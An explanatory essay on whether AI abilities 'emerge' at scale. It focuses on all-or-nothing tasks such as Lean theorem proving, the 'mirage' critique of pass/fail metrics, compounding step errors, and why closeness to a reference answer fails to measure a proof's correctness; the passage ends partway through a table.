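# All-or-nothing tasks such as theorem proving, and how to tell whether an AI ability has emerged

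## What emergence means and which tasks are truly all or nothing

In research on large language models, emergence is the appearance in larger models of an ability that smaller ones lack. The term caught on in 2022, when researchers collected dozens of tasks on which models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then did well. A year later, a group at Stanford argued that most of these jumps were artifacts of pass/fail scoring. Their argument is hardest to assess on tasks where pass/fail scoring seems to be the only kind that makes sense. Theorem proving is the clearest example, since a proof either establishes its theorem or does not.

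### Tokens, loss, scaling laws and accuracy

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are pieces of text such as short words, fragments of longer words, digits and punctuation marks. To write an answer, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training. People usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters.

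Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log p. This is 0 when p is 1, about 0.7 when p is 0.5, and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The model's loss is the average over a large body of text.

A scaling law is a formula, usually a power law, that links a model's loss to its size, training data or compute (the amount of calculation used in training). It is fitted to existing models. For a model with N parameters, it might be L(N) = (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative, so every tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by the same factor. If α = −0.1, each tenfold increase reduces the loss by about a fifth. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such curves span more than seven orders of magnitude, which makes it fairly easy to forecast the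 loss of a model nobody has built yet.

Most people care more about what a model can do than about its loss, and they measure this with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and accuracy is the share of tasks the model gets right. MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that comes up often in this debate, covers 57 subjects from mathematics to law. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

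### The 2022 definition

Accuracy does not always improve smoothly, even when loss falls smoothly. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. On a graph of performance against scale, performance stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance.

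In their first example, a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 68 billion, so the same ability can emerge at different sizes in different models. Better training data can also change the threshold. People can badly misread the flat part of the curve, as they did with Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change they had suggested.

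In the Stanford paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) identified two properties of emergent abilities in this literature. One is sharpness, meaning that the ability seems to go from absent to present all at once. The other is unpredictability, meaning that it does so at a scale nobody foresaw. The two don't always occur together. Water freezing, which Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* compares to these jumps, is sharp but entirely predictable. Unpredictability is more worrying because a dangerous ability that arrives without warning leaves no time to prepare.

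The two properties are also needed because the bare definition is too broad. "Smaller models lack it, larger models have it" is true of almost everything a language model does, because a model with one or two parameters can do nothing at all. Wei concedes this in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply to critics, and mentions a suggestion to name a specific size threshold. The term is therefore useful when it means an ability that weaker models lack and stronger models have, and that appears sharply and at a point that can't be predicted from the weaker models.

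Some researchers define emergence differently. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a definition that uses loss instead of model size, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) return to the physicist Philip Anderson's definition, in which a complex system obeys laws of its own that nobody could deduce from its parts. They argue that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense. But the 2022 definition remains the usual one, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still introduces the subject with it, alongside the Stanford objection.

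### What a proof is and what Lean checks

A mathematical proof is a chain of reasoning that starts from accepted assumptions and guarantees the conclusion in every case the theorem covers. Confirming the conclusion in a great many cases does not prove the theorem.

One could try to prove that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 40 by checking the 41 cases one at a time. The value is 41 for n = 0, 43 for n = 1 and 47 for n = 2, all prime, and the values stay prime through n = 39, which gives 1601. An author might check these 40 cases correctly and write "similarly" for the last. But the last value is 40² + 40 + 41 = 1681, which is 41 × 41, so the claim is false even though 40 of the 41 steps are sound. In most unfinished proofs the theorem is true and somebody could fill the gap, but the correct steps alone don't show whether that is the case.

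A formal proof includes every step, even those that mathematicians writing in prose usually leave to the reader. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes it as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, which in practice takes a computer. The software for this is called a proof assistant, and Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians. Its users share a library, Mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems that any new proof can cite. Lean's core is a small program, the kernel, that only checks proofs. Other parts of the system help people or AI models find and write proofs, but a bug in those parts cannot cause Lean to accept an invalid proof, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

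Lean's equivalent of the author's "similarly" is `sorry`, which Mathlib's *Control flow* describes as a temporary placeholder for an unfinished proof. It lets the rest of the file compile, with a warning, by using an axiom that can prove any statement, true or false. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's reference manual shows that assuming one false statement is enough to allow a one-line proof of 2 = 5. According to the manual's advice on validating proofs, the editor marks a theorem as accepted even when an earlier result it relies on contains a `sorry`. A separate command reveals the `sorry` by listing every axiom the theorem depends on, including those used in earlier results.

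The kernel checks the proof, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. He writes out what looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The statement compiles, but it can't be proved.

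Anyone relying on a Lean proof therefore has several things to check, each with a yes or no answer. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, lists whether the proof passes the checker, whether it adds extra axioms and whether the formal statement matches the informal claim. The largest recent case went through all these checks in about a day. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Anthropic's Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. Several checkers were used because any one of them could have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*,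 recalls a spike of bugs earlier that year in the kernel and in other checkers, as AI models became good at finding them.

A proof written in prose is also meant to be judged correct or incorrect, but the judgment is less clear-cut. Torres (2026) records in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that a 940-page human-written draft proof of the hypothesis appeared on the same day as Alpöge's code, and that within hours readers using AI models were reporting problems in it.

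### Which tasks are binary

A task is binary if each attempt counts only as a success or a failure. Many benchmark questions are binary only because someone chose to mark them that way. A workable test for this is to loosen the pass mark slightly and look at which attempts now pass.

A physics question whose answer is 9.81 might give credit only for a match to two decimal places. If the examiner accepted anything within 0.1 instead, the accepted answers would still be estimates of the same quantity, only rougher ones. The cut-off is a convention, and another examiner could set it elsewhere. Multiple-choice questions are similar. Under the usual rule, written out formally by Schaeffer and colleagues, a model scores 1 if it gives the correct option more probability than any other, and 0 otherwise. A model that puts 0.30 on the right answer and 0.31 on a wrong one therefore scores 0, but would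 score 1 if those two figures were reversed. An examiner could record the probability itself without losing anything, as *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) did for MMLU.

If proofs were allowed one gap, any statement, true or false, could be proved, including the false claim about n² + n + 41, because the gap could be the entire proof. Theorem proving is binary by nature because no slightly more lenient version of the task exists.

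Writing a program is also all or nothing by nature when somebody needs it to meet its specification for every input. Lean's home page shows a search program with a theorem that if the program searches part of a sorted list and reports that a value is not there, then it is not there. A version that overlooked only the last entry would answer most searches correctly, but the theorem would be false of it. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, said in an interview with The Peterman Post that whatever you can express in mathematics about your program, you can verify. A great deal of software is useful even with known bugs, though, and the number of tests it has to pass is a convention.

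People disagree about whether arithmetic is all or nothing. Wei argues that a user who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and nothing else, so giving 37 partial credit is unhelpful, and any way of doing it would be arbitrary. Quanta Magazine reports the opposite intuition, that 376 is a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. Both views seem partly right, because a marker who allows an error of two is testing estimation, which is a real ability but a different one from addition. Whether a benchmark should test addition or estimation depends on what the answer will be used for.

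Mathematics has awkward cases too, because an attempt that fails to prove a theorem may still be valuable. The Riemann hypothesis says that an infinite family of points, the non-trivial zeros of a certain function, all lie on one line. A week before Alpöge's announcement, theHigherGeometer (2026), a pseudonymous poster, drew attention to a Lean proof that this holds for every such point up to height 10⁸. The proof took 66 million lines of code, excluding documentation and blank lines, and more than 240,000 hours of processor time. The poster found it very impressive as engineering but remarked that the result was never in doubt. It still fell far short of the theorem, and was longer than the full proof that followed.

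Buzzard describes a subtler case. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves Corollary 5.4 instead, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement already. Proving a weaker bound can also be partial progress. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million, and mathematicians rightly celebrated, although the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs differ by 2.

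None of this puts degrees into the original task. The special case, the corollary and the weaker bound are theorems in their own right, each with a proof that is either complete or not. Their authors succeeded fully at one binary task while another stayed open. (How many marks such work deserves in an examination is a separate matter, which marking schemes settle.)

### Three questions that often run together

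People arguing about emergence on tasks like these often confuse three questions. Is the outcome of an attempt binary? Does the success probability, the chance that a given model succeeds on one attempt, rise steeply from weaker to stronger models? And did the model itself change abruptly, with a new mechanism appearing inside it? It is easy to make the mistake of assuming that a yes to the first question means a yes to the other two.

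Each attempt at a task can be pass or fail while the success rate rises gradually. A footballer's penalty kick either goes in or doesn't, but a player can improve from scoring half of them to scoring three quarters over ten seasons. Similarly, a model that proves a given theorem on 3 attempts out of 10 has a success probability of 0.3, and the next model's could be 0.35.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) supplies a simple way to see how the questions separate: a hidden score that varies continuously, and a threshold it has to exceed. Suppose that each attempt at a theorem has such a score, reflecting how well the search for a proof went, that the scores scatter around the model's average in a bell curve, and that the attempt yields a complete proof only when its score exceeds 5. Let the average rise by one point with each larger model. The success probabilities then depend heavily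 on how widely the attempts scatter:

| Model's average score | Success probability, narrow scatter (standard deviation 0.5) | Success probability, wide scatter (standard deviation 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00003 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 0.99997 | 0.66 |

Both columns have a binary outcome, and the models improve by the same even steps in each. Yet one column looks like a textbook case of emergence and the other like slow progress. So we can't tell whether the success probability will rise steeply just from knowing that the outcome is binary. Even when it does rise steeply, we can't conclude that anything abrupt happened inside the model.

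A sudden improvement can also look gradual. Suppose a new mechanism raises the average from 3 to 7 between one model and the next. With wide scatter, the success probability rises from 0.34 to 0.66, more gently than it does for the steadily improving models in the narrow column. Something similar may be true of loss. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) supports the view that models learn individual skills abruptly, and that the smooth loss curve is the sum of many such small jumps.

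We therefore need evidence from inside a model to tell whether it changed abruptly. *From Approximation to Emergence* uses a separate term for this, mechanistic emergence, and requires evidence from interventions, such as disabling a component to see whether the ability disappears. It is unclear how often the jumps on benchmark graphs would pass such a test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists as an open question which changes in behaviour reflect genuine changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

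## How pass/fail scoring turns steady improvement into a jump

Steady improvement can look like a jump when passing depends on a hidden score reaching a threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues worked out another way this can happen, which doesn't depend on a hidden score. An answer made of many tokens is right only if every token is right.

### From loss to whole answers

Their derivation starts from the scaling law given earlier, loss = (N/c)^α. The power law is only for illustration, and any smooth fall would do. Since loss is −log p, we can work backwards to p, the probability of the right token:

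p = exp(−loss) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

As models grow, the loss falls smoothly towards 0 and p rises smoothly towards 1.

Now suppose that the answer has L tokens and that the scorer accepts it only if all of them are right. If each token is right with probability p, whatever happens to the others, then

accuracy ≈ p^L = exp(−L × (N/c)^α)

The scorer could instead use edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. If each digit is a token, 6902 is at distance 1 from 6912. If we ignore insertions and deletions, the average distance is about L(1 − p), the expected number of wrong tokens.

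Both scores depend on the same p, but they respond to it very differently. For an answer with 50 steps:

| p for each step | Loss per step | Chance that all 50 are right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 8% | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 61% | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 95% | 0.05 |

As p rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the average number of wrong steps falls from 5 to 0.5, and the probability of success rises from about 1 in 200 to about 3 in 5. Anyone who saw only the pass/fail results would probably conclude that the weaker model couldn't do the task at all.

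It is tempting to conclude that longer answers produce steeper curves, but the algebra doesn't quite support that. L simply multiplies the loss. On a graph with model size on a logarithmic axis, as in most plots of emergence, this moves the whole curve to the right and leaves its shape alone. If loss halves with every tenfold increase in size, a 50-token answer reaches any given accuracy about 3.3 tenfold increases later than a 5-token answer does. So the length of the answer determines how long the flat stretch lasts, while the steepness of the rise depends on α, which is to say on how fast the loss falls. (A very steep rise could therefore still mean that a model's progress on the task is accelerating, and telling that apart from mere compounding takes a separate test.)

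Multiple-choice questions need only one token, so compounding can't explain jumps there. Those jumps happen because the grade depends only on which option the model ranks highest. When a model's probability for the right one of two options rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its grade jumps from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for a question like this is the squared gap between 1 and that probability, only improves from 0.26 to 0.24.

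Besides the metric, Schaeffer and colleagues name two causes of apparent jumps, too little test data and too few large models. A benchmark of 100 questions has a resolution of about 1%, so a model whose true success rate is 0.5% will score zero about 60% of the time. More questions or repeated sampling on each question would fix this. As for large models, OpenAI offered GPT-3 in four sizes at the time, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. An improvement spread evenly over the 26-fold gap between the last two would look like a single jump.

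### The tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and vision models

These experiments date from early 2023 and the models are long obsolete, but they remain the main evidence for the argument. The group asked the GPT-3 family to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. The models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits when the group required an exact match, but improved smoothly with size when it rescored the same outputs by edit distance.

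They then went back to exact match and generated more test questions. Even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy rose smoothly with model size. This result matters most for proofs because it kept the original pass mark and measured performance against it more precisely, whereas edit distance substitutes an easier test. The model's third prediction, about answer length, also held. As answers grew from one digit to five, accuracy fell roughly geometrically and edit distance grew roughly linearly.

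Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't query some models, so they analysed those models' published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks scored by many different metrics. They used an existing measure of emergence, which divides a model family's total improvement by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes, so a curve with one big leap scores high. Of the 39 preferred metrics for BIG-Bench tasks, at most 5 showed a possible jump. In a separate list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, multiple-choice grade and exact string match together accounted for over 92% of the cases.

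The 92% figure does not settle whether the metrics cause the jumps. Both metrics are common in benchmarks, so many of the cases would appear under them whatever the cause. A better test is to keep the task and the model the same and change only the metric. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports this test for Google's LaMDA models, on tasks where multiple-choice grade had shown a jump. The jump disappeared under the Brier score.

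Another problem is that some combinations will look emergent by chance, since there are at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics each and about 10 model families to search. The paper puts the number of combinations at around a million. Multiplying its own figures gives 88,000, which is still enough for chance jumps to be a concern.

In the last set of experiments, the group deliberately tried to produce emergent abilities in vision models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the share of images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, a sudden "ability" to reconstruct images appeared. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed similar jumps when they got credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly. In a 2024 interview,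 Brando Miranda, one of the three researchers, compared this to an intervention, in which you change one variable to see what it causes. The experiments show that a metric can create a jump without a sudden change in the model, but they can't show that the metric created any particular jump in a language model, so the rescoring of GPT-3 and LaMDA is needed as well.

### What the paper left open

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that nothing in their paper should be read as claiming that large language models cannot have emergent abilities, though people often cite it as proof that emergence isn't real. They also grew more cautious between drafts. In the May 2023 preprint, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, but in the version published at the NeurIPS conference that year, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities".

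The published version also allows that some abilities may really appear abruptly. The scaling law might have a break, with performance following one power law up to a certain size and a different one beyond it. Or a task might need several discrete skills that only larger networks have the capacity to learn in full. A smooth curve under one metric doesn't rule out either possibility for other tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* points to sharp changes that researchers have since found in continuous metrics too.

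### Barak's hurdle

Boaz Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, uses the analogy of someone learning to jump over a one-metre hurdle. With training, the height of their jump increases steadily. But if the coach writes down only whether they cleared the hurdle, the record will show a long run of failures and then, over a fairly short period, a change to regular success.

Barak accepts all this but still denies that emergent abilities are only a mirage. For many real tasks, especially reasoning, the all-or-nothing requirement is part of the task itself. A long chain of reasoning needs every step to be right, because one wrong step can throw off everything after it.

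He also argues that to forecast success by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, you have to know the steps, and for many tasks nobody knows them until somebody has solved the task. So even a perfect forecast of the loss of a model trained with ten times as much compute might not reveal which new tasks the model will be able to solve.

This seems right to me for proofs in particular. We can make a reasonable forecast of whether an AI will add two 50-digit numbers correctly, because we can list the steps in advance and measure p, the chance of getting each step right, on single digits. But nobody knows how long the shortest proof of an open conjecture is, and the length greatly affects the chance of success. If p is 0.95, a 50-step proof has an 8% chance of success, and a 200-step proof has less than 1 chance in 25,000.

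Knowing the proof's length wouldn't be enough to predict success either. Suppose 49 of the 50 steps are routine, with p = 0.99, and the other requires an unusual idea that the model finds once in a thousand attempts. The average p is 0.97, which gives an estimated success probability of 0.97^50, or about 22%, but the real probability is 0.06%. The estimate is far too high because averaging obscures the effect of the one hard step, and before the proof exists there may be no way to tell which step that is, or that there is one.

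The mirage argument therefore explains how a sharp rise can come from smooth improvement, but it lets researchers predict the rise only when they already know what the steps are, how many there are and how hard they are.

### When errors are not independent

The formula p^L assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that this assumption is false, and in the appendix they describe a related shortcut as "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry". They keep the independence assumption because the resulting curves look like the published ones.

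By definition, the chance that every step is right equals the chance that the first is right, times the chance that the second is right given that the first was, and so on. Using a single p for every factor in this product and every task in the benchmark is an assumption that could be wrong, especially since p is usually measured on short tasks. The GPT-3 data were only a weak test of this assumption, because the answers had at most five digits.

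Better tests have since come from longer tasks, and they mostly show accuracy falling below the formula. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, had models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro replace each letter of a string with the next one in the alphabet, add long numbers, and multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics, without tools. In all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell faster with length than p^L does. It stayed high at first and then dropped sharply, at lengths ranging from 7 to 344 steps. Each prompt contained ten problems, so longer problems also required much longer replies, which may explain some of the effect.

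A follow-up in the same study gives more direct evidence that the same steps are easier in a shorter task. When Hou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro multiply the symbol strings in two separate pieces, the length at which it got half of the problems right rose from about 80 to 136. Under p^L, splitting the task would not have helped, because two halves with success probabilities of p^(L/2) multiply back to p^L.

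Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this by giving two open models the same problem at two lengths and scoring only the opening steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on those shared steps. The longer lists of data in the prompt seemed to be the largest single reason.

Another reason is that a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a table of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total as the words arrived one at a time. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then edited the conversation history to vary how many of a model's past totals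 were wrong. The more wrong totals the history contained, the more new errors the model made. Models trained to reason at length before answering didn't have this problem.

The gap can be large on ordinary mathematics too. *R-Horizon* (2025) chained competition-style problems so that each needed the answer to the one before, and gave credit only if a model solved them all. One model with 7 billion parameters solved 93.6% of single problems from the MATH500 benchmark. If it had kept that success rate on every problem in a chain, it would have completed about 59% of chains of eight, but it completed 11.8%. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems from a harder competition but only 24.6% of chains of five, where the same calculation predicts about 51%. Some of the failures came from models stopping early, which reflects difficulty with long tasks more than with mathematics.

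*LongProc* (2025), which tests models on long procedural outputs, found that error rates rose with length in most cases, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's error rate stayed nearly constant on two of the tasks. A model that corrects its own mistakes could score above p^L, because one wrong step would no longer make the whole answer fail.

Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. Suppose every task in a benchmark has 50 steps, with p = 0.99 for half the tasks and p = 0.90 for the other half. The average p is 0.945, and 0.945^50 is about 6%, but the model would score about 31% because it gets most of the easier tasks right.

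Something like this may explain why the philosopher Toby Ord changed his mind. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that AI agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a task would take a human, so that doubling the length of a task squares the success probability. This is p^L with minutes in place of tokens, and it fitted data from the research organisation METR fairly well. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted a new analysis by Gus Hamilton in which agents succeed at long tasks more often than a constant rate predicts. Zhao proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the failure rate within each task is constant or rising, so the curve doesn't establish that agents get more reliable as they go along. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original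 essay.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that even within a single task, long answers are more likely to be correct than p^L implies, because only 5% to 10% of tokens are decisive and their number grows more slowly than the length of the answer. The paper presents this as a synthesis of other people's findings, and nobody has yet measured all the quantities in its formula on one benchmark. The argument may well hold for essays, where a clumsy word does no harm, but it is less convincing for formal proofs, where the checker reads every symbol.

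These effects matter for emergence because they change the curve from weaker models to stronger ones. In both Sinha's experiments and *R-Horizon*, larger models lost less accuracy as tasks got longer. A weak model therefore falls further below its p^L than a strong one does, so success on any given long task rises later and more steeply than the formula predicts from short tasks. Mixing tasks of different difficulty makes the benchmark's average start rising earlier and climb more gently. A benchmark of theorems can thus show slow, steady progress even though the success probability on each theorem rises sharply over a narrow range of models.

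## Why closeness to a reference answer does not measure a proof

Edit distance, which smoothed out the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic, needs a target to compare the answer with. For a sum, the target is the correct digits in order, and an answer is right exactly when its distance is 0. The probability of the target text is an even better measure, because if only one string counts as correct, the chance that the model writes that string is its success probability.

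Even in arithmetic, a small edit can produce a large error. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. The answers 2724 and 9725 are each one edit away from the correct sum, but the first is off by 7,000 and the second by only 1. A theorem, unlike a sum, can have many correct proofs, so there is no single target to measure closeness to.

### Many proofs of one theorem

Mathematicians often prove a known theorem again by other means. Nikolaou (2026), in *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, mentions a catalogue of more than 200 proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders that square numbers leave. Small theorems have several proofs too. Take the claim that n² + n is even for every whole number n:

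- Proof A: n² + n = n(n + 1). One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so the product is even.
- Proof B: n² and n are either both even or both odd. Either way, their sum is even.
- Attempt C: n² + n = n(n + 1). One of any two consecutive whole numbers is odd, so the product is even.

Suppose A is the reference. A score based on closeness to A would put C far above B, because C differs from A by one word, while B has hardly a phrase in common with it. But of the two, only B is valid. Every statement in C is true, since one of two consecutive numbers is odd and their product is even, but the second fact doesn't follow from the first. For example, 3 × 5 has an odd factor and is odd.

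Models do make mistakes like C. *Towards Proof Synthesis Guided by Neural Machine Translation for Intuitionistic Propositional Logic* (2017) describes neural networks that wrote formal proofs in a simple logic. A proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" has to take a pair (x₁, x₂) and return (x₂, x₁). The networks' output returned (x₁, x₁) instead.

To address this, the same paper measured the distance from each attempt to the nearest correct proof instead of to a fixed reference. On average, about 19% of an attempt's parts had to change. This scores B fairly, but it requires searching through the correct proofs, and the researchers considered only proofs of size nine or less. It also doesn't fix the problem with C, which is still one word away from a valid proof.

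Another possible fix is to supply several references. ROUGE-L-Sum, one of the text-similarity scores in BIG-Bench, allows this. As Schaeffer and colleagues explain in an appendix, it finds the words that a text shares, in order, with each reference, then combines the matches. In the example they quote, a five-word text shares two words with one reference and three with another, and gets credit for the four distinct words matched. This may be reasonable for a summary of a news article, but a text that began like one reference proof and ended like another could get nearly full marks without proving anything.

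More sophisticated distances can rank the same proofs in different orders. Nikolaou compared 19 ways to measure the distance between two proofs, using five formal proofs that there are infinitely many primes. Three were versions of Euclid's proof, which multiplies all the primes on a supposedly complete list, adds 1 and finds a prime factor that is not on the list. The fourth was Goldbach's, which builds an infinite sequence of numbers with no common factors, and the fifth was Furstenberg's, which uses topology. Distances based on raw text did not distinguish a rewritten version of Euclid's proof from a new argument. Distances based on the library results that each proof uses placed Goldbach's proof closer to Euclid's than Furstenberg's, as a mathematician would expect. Distances based on what the proofs compute placed Furstenberg's closer, because his argument, run on a finite list of primes,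 produces the same missing prime as Euclid's.

These distances could help show whether a proof contains a new idea, but they don't measure success, since all five proofs are valid. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as identical, a rule called proof irrelevance. Nikolaou points out that this makes Lean's notion of sameness useless for comparing arguments, but it is the right one for counting successes.

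### The probability of one proof

The probability of the reference text runs into the same difficulty. If a model writes each possible text y with probability P(y), then

success probability = the sum of P(y) over all valid proofs y

*Compositional Hardness of Code in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a sum of this kind for programming problems, taken over every valid way to break a problem into parts. In a sum over valid proofs, the probability of the reference proof is only one term, so it can't exceed the probability of success but can be far below it.

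Here are two imaginary models attempting the theorem about n² + n, with proof A as the reference:

| Text that the model writes | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof A, word for word | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Any other valid proof | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Attempt C | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Any other invalid text | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| **Success probability** | **0.62** | **0.10** |

Model 2 assigns the reference 2.5 times as much probability, so its total loss on that text is lower (3.0 versus 3.9). Its attempts will also usually be closer to the reference, because most of them are attempt C. But it proves the theorem only about a sixth as often.

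A model can be far more likely to write a correct proof than to write the reference proof, even when there is only one idea for a proof. Suppose a formal proof contains ten labels, and a model picks each label at random from five equally good names. This gives 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, versions of the same proof. If the model always writes one of these versions, its success probability is 1, but it gives the reference version a probability of about one in ten million. It could lower its loss by learning which names the reference author prefers, without becoming able to prove any more theorems.

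Training can have the same flaw. *Learning Math Reasoning from Self-Sampled Correct and Partially-Correct Solutions* (2022) argues that the standard method of training a model on one reference solution per problem relies on the assumption that no other solution is correct. For models that reason at length before they answer, the probability of a proof also depends on that reasoning, so its probability immediately after the question may be a poor guide to how often the model would produce it after reasoning.

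In an extreme example from *SCOPE* (2026), a model that wrote whole proofs directly got 96.4% of tokens right on 48 held-out examples, but a checker accepted none of its proofs for 218 test problems. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the held-out examples resembled the training data and the test problems required long chains of steps. Still, the compounding of token errors could alone account for most of the gap. At 96.4% accuracy per token, and with independent errors, a model would reproduce a 200-token proof less than once in 1,500 attempts. *SCOPE* attributes the failures to wrong numbers in the proofs.

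### BLEU and working programs

Programmers ran into this problem before people working on proofs did, since many different programs can do the same job. The usual text score was BLEU, a metric from machine translation that measures how many short runs of words a text shares with a reference.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tested BLEU on Codex, an early model for writing code. They wrote 164 small programming problems by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each, and counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. They then computed the BLEU score of each program written by the 12-billion-parameter Codex model against the problem's reference solution. The scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. The researchers concluded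 that a better BLEU score might not mean more working programs.

Chen and colleagues also tried using the model's own probabilities to choose among programs. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt each. When they generated 100 attempts per problem and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token, the success rate rose to 44.5%. But for 77.5% of the problems, at least one of the 100 attempts passed the tests. So the probabilities gave some information about whether a program worked, but not nearly enough to replace the tests. Choosing by total log-probability instead of the average could be slightly worse than choosing at random.

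These models are long out of date, but the same comparison has since given the same result for Lean. In *Benchmarking Testing in Automated Theorem Proving*, Kim, Han and Hwang (2026) gave 18 models theorems described in English and asked for both the formal statement and the proof. In their example of an error, a model asked for a + b = b + a might produce a + b = a + b. The two statements contain the same symbols and both have valid proofs, but the second is trivial. To catch such cases, they put each generated theorem into the original's library and checked whether all the later theorems that depend on it still compiled. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the 18 models, 80.3% of theorems compiled on their own and 38.9% passed the stricter test. BLEU did not separate the good theorems from the bad.

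Most of that gap wouldn't arise in ordinary theorem proving, where someone fixes the statement in advance and the model only has to prove it. In that case the kernel's check is enough, and there is even less reason to use BLEU.

### Legal moves and checkmate

Proofs are hard to score by closeness partly because a theorem can have many valid proofs. A chess problem with a single winning move doesn't have that complication, so it is a good case for examining a different surrogate measure, whether the model at least follows the rules.

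In BIG-Bench's checkmate-in-one task, the model reads the moves of a game up to a point where one more move gives checkmate, and has to name that move. In the example that *ChessGPT* (2023) reproduces, capturing on h7 with the bishop scores 1 and every other listed move scores 0. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the task tests whether a model can keep track of the board, connect moves that are far apart in the text, and understand the rules well enough to avoid illegal moves. A researcher could therefore record the share of a model's answers that are legal moves as a smoother measure of progress towards finding checkmate.

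To find out whether it really is one, we would need both rates for the same models at several sizes. *Galactica* (2022), which describes a family of language models for science, gives the checkmate rate for five sizes:

| Parameters | Checkmates found |
|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.54% |
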